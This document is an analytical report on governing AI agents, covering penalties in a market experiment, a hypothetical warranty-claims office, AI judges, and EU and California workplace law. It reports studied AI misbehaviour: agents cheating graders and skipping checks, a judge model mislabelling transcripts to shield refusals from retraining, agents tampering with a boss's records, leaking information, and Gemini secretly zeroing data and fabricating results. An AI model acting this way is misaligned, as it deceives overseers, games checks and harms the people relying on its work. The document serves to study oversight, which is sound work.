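### What the market experiment leaves open

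The threat of penalties alone did not keep most firms in line, so the system had to intervene repeatedly. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, or about eight warnings and fines per run. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour hadn't lasted long enough.

The fines may not account for all of the improvement. Agents in the third condition also read a notice every round stating what the system monitored, whether they were under review and how to recover. Adding a fourth group that received the same notices but paid no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

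Another problem is that the score measures how the firms divided production, not what customers paid, and it uses two of the signs that the program penalised. Lin's firms often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other, which the study defines as severe division. But with 85 units of each good on the market, the price would be 57.5, lower than the 63 that customers would pay if each firm chose its most profitable output given the other's output. So the lower scores show that firms specialised less, but they don't establish that customers were better off.

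Most importantly for whistleblowing, no agent in the market reported anything. The program worked from complete public records that always showed which firm had produced what, so the experiment tests what happens once a governing system has good evidence. Ye and Steinhardt tested how to filter reports, but their platform could only remove agents, not warn or fine them. Neither experiment follows a case from an agent's report through a ruling to a graduated penalty and a remedy for the victim.

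The next table sets the main proposals beside the tests on language-model agents described so far.

| Measure | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Warnings, fines and suspensions by a central program | Yes, in a market with two firms |
| Reliability scores for agents that report | Yes, in three simulations |
| Permanent removal after a report | Yes, in the same three simulations |
| Official channel with somebody answering complaints | Not compared with an unanswered channel |
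| Votes on disputes | Agents have voted in games and simulated towns, but without a comparison with a referee |
| Agents cutting off a peer's computing power | Proposed only |
| Deposits and payments for disputing fakes | Illustrated above, not tested |
| Training agents on the penalties | Proposed only |

### Where the comparison with villages fails

A farmer in Törbel had only one identity, but a developer can make fifty copies of an agent in seconds, each with a clean record. If every new agent is entitled to a first warning, the developer can get more warnings by making more copies. Copies can also outvote everyone else. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Idowu and colleagues that lists "identity fluidity" among the open problems.

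Tomašev and colleagues (2025) propose giving agents lasting cryptographic identities. A digital signature can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key. It can't stop a developer from requesting a new key once the old one has a bad record, so getting a new identity would have to be a greater burden than the penalty it avoids. Organisers could instead count offences by model, but in DeepMind's swarm this would have punished the 24 whistleblowers for what 14 copies of the same model did.

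Ostrom's villagers expected to use the same pasture for decades, and a farmer's bad reputation could follow him for years. DeepMind's run lasted 85 minutes. A ban from the next conference doesn't threaten an agent that will stop within the hour and remember nothing, because it has no future standing to protect. The organisers can keep a record after the agent stops, but that mainly helps others decide whether to admit it. The firms in the market experiment kept their notes throughout, and penalties might work less well on agents that start each round without notes from earlier ones.

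In a village, the person who breaks a rule pays the fine, but an AI agent has no income of its own. It pursues points only as far as its training or instructions make it. The developer or customer who runs the agent bears the real losses, such as wasted computing time. Fining them could work because they can change the agent's instructions or replace it, though they may not have known what it was doing.

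A community of people or agents can also govern itself well at the expense of outsiders. OpenAI's agents respected holds and vetoes while they attacked Hugging Face, and two firms that quietly divide a market cooperate well while harming their customers. Giving agents a say in their own rules protects outsiders only if somebody represents those outsiders. For a library of proofs, they are the mathematicians who will rely on it.

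### What a penalty can mean for an agent

An agent with frozen weights receives a fine only as text. The market experiment gives some reason to think such text can change behaviour, since firms set up to maximise profit divided the market less once fines reduced their profit. This partly answers Gans and Holden's doubt about whether a nominal penalty changes what an agent prefers, but only for agents whose task is to earn what the fine takes away. An agent told to finish a proof might not change its behaviour when fined.

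Revoking an agent's access works regardless of what the agent wants or knows, so a mistake does serious harm. An innocent agent can't work, and the group loses whatever it would have contributed. A temporary ban limits this damage. An even milder option is to let a suspected agent keep working while a referee checks its submissions before anyone else can see them.

News of a penalty deterred Okamoto's purchasing agents but not most of Vaid's coding agents, so organisers can't rely on publicity to deter cheating. Agents can also learn how to cheat from a notice that explains exactly how another agent fooled the grader. Naming the rule, the penalty and the cancelled problem gives other agents most of what they need. Only the agents and people responsible for checking proofs would need the code itself.

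Agents that expect a penalty may hide what they did, as OpenAI's agents did. Redwood Research reports that those agents considered any agent that had seen a forbidden answer "poisoned". Such an agent would have less reason to disguise anything if it could report what it had seen and receive a new task. The market's credits were meant to provide a similar way to return to good standing, but firms earned only 30 credits, compared with 427 fines. Idowu's review also includes leniency for whistleblowers, which competition authorities use to persuade cartel members to confess. Leniency might have suited prover-zeta, which cheated but also told the organisers how to fix the grader.

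Finally, a developer can use penalties to change an agent's weights. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training models on an institution's cases, sanctions and recoveries, but they haven't tried it. Such training would discourage only the cheating that the institution catches. If it catches 60% of crude fakes and 10% of well-disguised ones, an agent could learn to disguise its fakes instead of giving them up. Developers could guard against this by keeping some checks out of training and using them afterwards to test whether the agent had become more honest or just harder to catch.

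## What does this mean for workplaces managed by AI?

In autonomous workplace management, a company uses AI systems to assign work to agents or people, judge the results and impose penalties. The organisers had the same jobs at DeepMind's conference. If such a system fails, it may harm customers waiting for a refund or employees who lose their jobs.

Many firms already let software direct their staff. *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (Kobie, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the survey, 90% of managers in the United States had at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. These tools can be much simpler than AI agents, so the survey doesn't show how many firms let agents manage anyone.

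### Businesses run by agents

In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff created a group of agents to start and run a tech company, and documented the experiment in his podcast *Shell Game*. He told one of them, Kyle, to act as chief executive. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, Kyle was chief executive only in its instructions. The software gave it no control over the other agents, and Ratliff had not set them up to follow it.

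Kyle therefore had no way to discipline anyone. After Ratliff asked the agents about their weekend, they kept planning a company hike until they used up $30 of prepaid credit. Ratliff and his technical adviser later limited how many turns each agent could take in a meeting, but agents often used them for compliments. Science News does not mention Kyle dealing with bad work or a complaint.

Giving one agent a title made little difference in a larger trial either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that spent twelve hours building a fantasy game. In some swarms, the prompt named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The games were bad whether or not the swarm had a chief executive.

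A Google DeepMind study, also covered by Science News, found that teams do better when one agent delegates to the others and manages them. The two results may not conflict, because the same study found that teams work well mainly on tasks that split into independent parts, and the parts of a game depend heavily on one another.

Anthropic's Project Vend has had more commercial success. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes it as a profitable in-office shop run by an AI agent. But a shop can make a profit even if nobody handles complaints well, so its profit doesn't show how well an agent supervises others.

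James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, has built a virtual laboratory with something closer to a working supervisor. A professor agent coordinates student agents, while a critic agent looks for mistakes in everyone's work. The team designed new proteins, and two showed promise in simple laboratory tests. The critic gives feedback but doesn't impose penalties.

Agents with power over one another can misuse it because of a manager's mistake. Anthropic assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. All the models it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, when each was only following its instructions. The agents killed each other's processes and disabled each other's accounts.

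The outcome depended strongly on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A managing system that gives agents contradictory assignments could start the same kind of conflict, and then receive complaints from agents that sincerely believe a colleague is sabotaging them.

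### One violation in an invented claims office

A company that handles warranty claims for washing machines might have a managing agent that divides the claims among twenty other agents and awards a point for every claim marked "done". Before closing a claim, an agent must open the customer's photos, check the receipt and decide whether to pay. This takes ten minutes, so an honest agent closes six claims an hour.

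An agent called claims-7 starts skipping the photos and closes a claim every two minutes. The managing agent sees thirty completed claims an hour and sends it more work. If the other nineteen agents stay honest, claims-7 soon handles about a fifth of the company's claims (30 out of 144 an hour).

A customer writes back to ask why the company refused her claim, and the managing agent passes her message to claims-12. Claims-12 finds that claims-7 never opened her photos. It then spends an hour checking other claims, finds the same gap, and reports it with the claim numbers and the relevant log lines.

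The report may never get past the managing agent, whose instructions cover assigning claims but not handling accusations. The agent may reply politely and carry on, leaving claims-12 no better off than the agents whose complaints DeepMind's researchers read only after the run. The company can prevent this by appointing a person or a separate agent who rules on reports and earns nothing from completed claims.

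Even a conscientious reader may be too slow. Claims-7 closes thirty claims an hour, so it will close another 720 if the ruling takes a day. Other agents may also copy it once they see its claims accepted, as Vaid's coding agents did. The reader therefore needs a time limit, and when it runs out the software should act automatically, for example by putting all the disputed claims on hold and alerting a manager.

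If the reader agrees with claims-12 within the hour but can only advise, claims-7 keeps its points, and the managing agent, which uses points to assign claims, keeps sending it more. So the reader needs the power to suspend points. Suspending them only for the disputed claims would limit the harm from a false report, since an honest agent would get its points an hour late. The company would also have to reopen those claims, because taking points from claims-7 doesn't help the customer with the broken washing machine.

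The reader can also get the facts wrong. It might reject the report because claims-7 wrote "photos reviewed" in its notes. An appeal would let claims-12 ask someone else to check the raw log. Claims-7 could also use an appeal to point out, for example, that the log had failed to record photos it opened.

One reviewer with the complete file would probably judge an appeal better than a panel, which may ignore the only member that has seen the log. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

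Finally, claims-12 may be worse off for having reported. It spent an hour on the audit and lost six points as a result. If the managing agent replaces the slowest agent every night with a copy of the fastest, claims-12 could be replaced by a second claims-7, even if nobody intends to retaliate. To protect reporters, the company could give points for time spent on reports that the reader upholds, and stop the managing agent from replacing an agent because of that lost time.

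For AI agents, this protection mainly serves to keep them reporting. If an office removes agents that stop to check, a growing share of those left will be agents that carry on without checking.

Nobody has run this claims office as an experiment. Laboratory experiments on other tasks, such as proving theorems and writing short programs, are the basis for predicting that agents in a real one would skip checks, report each other or change their behaviour when they lost credit. The safest of these conclusions is that reports must reach a reader with the power to act on them, because a report that nobody acts on can't stop cheating, whatever kind of agent wrote it. It is much less certain that protecting reporters would help, since none of these experiments compared agents that lost points by reporting with agents that could report without losing any.

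### An AI judge that objects to the penalty

The company might use an AI judge as its reader, but Lynch and colleagues found that such a judge may change its verdict because of what will happen afterwards.

In one experiment, AI judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as an order to help maintain a surveillance system. The judges had to label whether the agent had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

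In one version, the prompt stated that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt stated that developers would instead train against transcripts labelled "compliant", it was wrong only 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the stated consequence. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that they were choosing the label to protect the refusals.

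Judges from other developers made these errors far less often (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example). But all the refusals came from a Claude model and concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as important. Other judges might make similar errors on different issues.

Lynch and colleagues also tried two remedies. A stricter definition of "compliant" raised Opus 4.8's accuracy to 92.2%. Under the original definition, letting the judge decline to answer reduced its wrong labels to 16.7%, but the judge mostly declined and never gave the correct label.

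In the claims office, the reader could answer a narrow factual question, such as whether claims-7 opened the photos, while somebody else chose the penalty. Leaving the consequence out of the prompt would probably help too. Doing so cut Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 27.8%, which is still too high for a judge whose verdicts can remove a worker. Lynch and colleagues tested consequences for a model's training, so an AI judge may react differently to a fine or a dismissal.

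### What happens when employees report

Firms have decades of experience with reports from human employees. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies.

Companies that used their internal reporting systems more had less legal trouble later. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, an increase in use of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. In the summary *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) argue that more reports indicate that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not necessarily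 that there are more problems.

That is a plausible reading, but the study found only an association, not a cause. Companies with more reports were also older and more profitable, and good management may separately encourage reports and prevent lawsuits. The data came from a firm that provides reporting systems, so it had an interest in the result.

The number of reports can also be a bad target. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* says many executive teams told the researchers that their goal was to have no reports at all. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees that the reporting system exists. A managing agent with the goal of reducing complaints could similarly engage in specification gaming by closing reports as duplicates or making the form harder to find.

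The finding about report volume may not carry over to agents. An employee who reports a colleague may be risking a career, so a large number of reports suggests that people trust the system. But an agent can file a thousand reports using only some computing time. A company would probably learn more from the share of reports that turn out to be correct than from the total.

### A law written for human speed

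The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires private companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The consolidated text from the European Union (2024) also contains rules on retaliation and on the rights of people accused in a report.

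Most of the duties in the claims office have some counterpart in the directive. The last column of the table is an untested suggestion.

| Duty | Nearest rule in the directive | Possible version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Named reader | An impartial person or department follows up | A reader that earns nothing from completed work |
| Time limit | Seven days to acknowledge, then three months to respond | An hour or less, then an automatic hold |
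| Power to suspend credit | "Diligent follow-up", without a specific power to freeze gains | A hold on the disputed work only |
| Appeal | A route to outside authorities, and a right to be heard for the accused | A second reviewer with the complete log |
| Protection for the reporter | A ban on retaliation | Credit for time spent on correct reports |

The time limits are too long for agents. If claims-7 worked around the clock and never ran out of claims, it could close 5,040 claims before the company had to acknowledge the report, and almost 70,000 before it had to respond. The directive sets maximum times, so a company can act sooner, but one that copied them into its procedures for agents would act hundreds of times too slowly.

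A person can't investigate every report within a deadline as short as an hour. The hold would let the company stop the damage quickly and still take days to make the final ruling.

The protection against retaliation addresses the difficulty of proving why someone was treated badly, which would also arise in the claims office. An employee who goes to court has to show that she made a report and that her employer then treated her worse. The court presumes that the two are connected, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons for doing so. A similar rule for the claims office would require the managing agent to justify replacing any agent that had recently filed a report.

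The directive protects people, so it almost certainly gives an AI agent no rights. It also covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas, including financial services, product safety and consumer protection. An employee who passes on what an agent found might be protected, but claims-12 would depend entirely on rules its company chose to adopt.

### Would an agent report its own boss?

The claims office is harder to protect if the wrongdoer is the person or system in charge. Lynch and colleagues tested how agents respond to wrongdoing by the people they work for.

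In one simulation, an agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company. The files show a $35,000 payment to his personal account and a lawyer's instruction not to notify investors until she approves the figures. Marcus asks the agent to send the notices anyway, and later to tidy up the records.

GPT-5.5 behaved very differently across runs. In one, it sent the notices and removed the line recording the payment, but refused to rewrite board minutes. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, and alerted the lawyer. It also warned investors while Marcus was away, after he had told it to stop acting.

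Agents tampered with the company's records in anywhere from none of 20 runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to all 20 (DeepSeek V4). So some models in this scenario readily helped a boss hide evidence, which is a more immediate danger to a company than an agent that reports too eagerly.

In a second simulation, an agent finds evidence that an AI company has published a false safety claim, and the company's leaders tell the agent to drop the matter. Across 13 models, agents sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. No model did so in more than 3 of its 20 runs.

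The count left out complaints inside the company and cases in which an agent got a person to act, so agents didn't necessarily keep quiet in the other 251 runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The agent then gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a question for researchers at other companies. It warned her that she could lose her job, but it had already given her reasons to take the risk.

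The low rate of outside reporting is what the developers want. In their published rules, OpenAI forbids its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and Anthropic tells Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue. An agent that follows these rules will complain internally or stop work if it discovers misconduct by its manager. A company that wants to hear about such misconduct therefore needs a reporting channel that bypasses the manager.

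In a third simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind DeepMind's swarm, helped run an AI experiment. In one run, it found that it had objected to the experiment twice and that the project lead had then restricted its right to post objections. It then secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment appeared to work but did nothing. Across all 20 runs, it interfered without permission in 19 and did so secretly in 11 of them.

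Lynch and colleagues didn't compare this with a version in which the lead answered the complaint, so we can't conclude that silencing the agent caused the sabotage. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

In the run with the zeros, Gemini admitted what it had done once the lead asked whether it had used the approved data. A managing system could ask similarly specific questions before awarding credit, such as what a particular photo showed. Answers alone would not be enough, because in another version Gemini made up results and directed a reviewer to the wrong file. The lead discovered this only by comparing the files.

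The researchers searched for scenarios in which models behave badly, and adjusted some of these scenarios to particular models. The rates of bad behavior they found show that these failures can happen, but don't estimate how often agents in real companies would tamper with records or sabotage work.

### When the accused is a person

Suppose the claims office also employs people, and claims-12 reports one of them, Dana, for closing claims without opening the photos. The log accurately shows that Dana didn't open them, but it doesn't record that Dana had looked at them on a customer's phone during a visit to the shop. Anyone relying on the log alone would wrongly conclude that Dana hadn't checked the photos.

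An operator can restore the points an agent loses when it is wrongly suspended, but Dana may lose wages she needs for rent, and later employers may hear why she left. An agent that emails its accusation to customers or the police would make the damage harder to undo. Lynch and colleagues prefer that an agent refuse to help further, because that does less harm if the agent is wrong about a person's guilt.

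Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when software checks everyone all the time. If a system checks 1,000 honest employees once a week and wrongly accuses one in a thousand each time, it makes about 52 false accusations a year. A human reviewer who catches nine out of ten errors would reduce this to about five, but one who approves every accusation would leave all 52.

The European Union's whistleblower directive gives people in Dana's position the presumption of innocence, a right to be heard and access to their file. It also requires penalties for anyone who knowingly reports false information. Those penalties may not deter false reports when the accuser is software, because the company can't meaningfully fine claims-12 and it may be impossible to show that anybody knew the report was false.

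Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

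The employer must also give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system, and the employee may request a description of the personal data the system used. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An earlier draft of the bill let workers sue for damages (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026), but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

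The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes automated decision systems as typically predictive AI that produces scores, classifications or recommendations. A managing agent built on a language model works differently, but the law probably covers it because its verdict that Dana should be dismissed is a recommendation.

The human check might still not help Dana. The law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the system used, so the reviewer could open the log, see no record of the photos and confirm the mistake. The law lists witness interviews as possible evidence but doesn't require them. Dana also gets the notice only when the employer announces the decision. If nobody asks for her side first, she may not get to explain about the phone until after she has lost her job.

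The law also leaves out much of what a managing system does. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments, and would have protected contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 doesn't define "disciplinary decision", so it is unclear whether Dana would be protected if the managing agent simply gave her fewer claims and her pay fell.

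The EU's AI Act treats AI used in employment as high-risk and imposes special obligations on its use. Those obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. California's rules on dismissal will therefore apply five months earlier.
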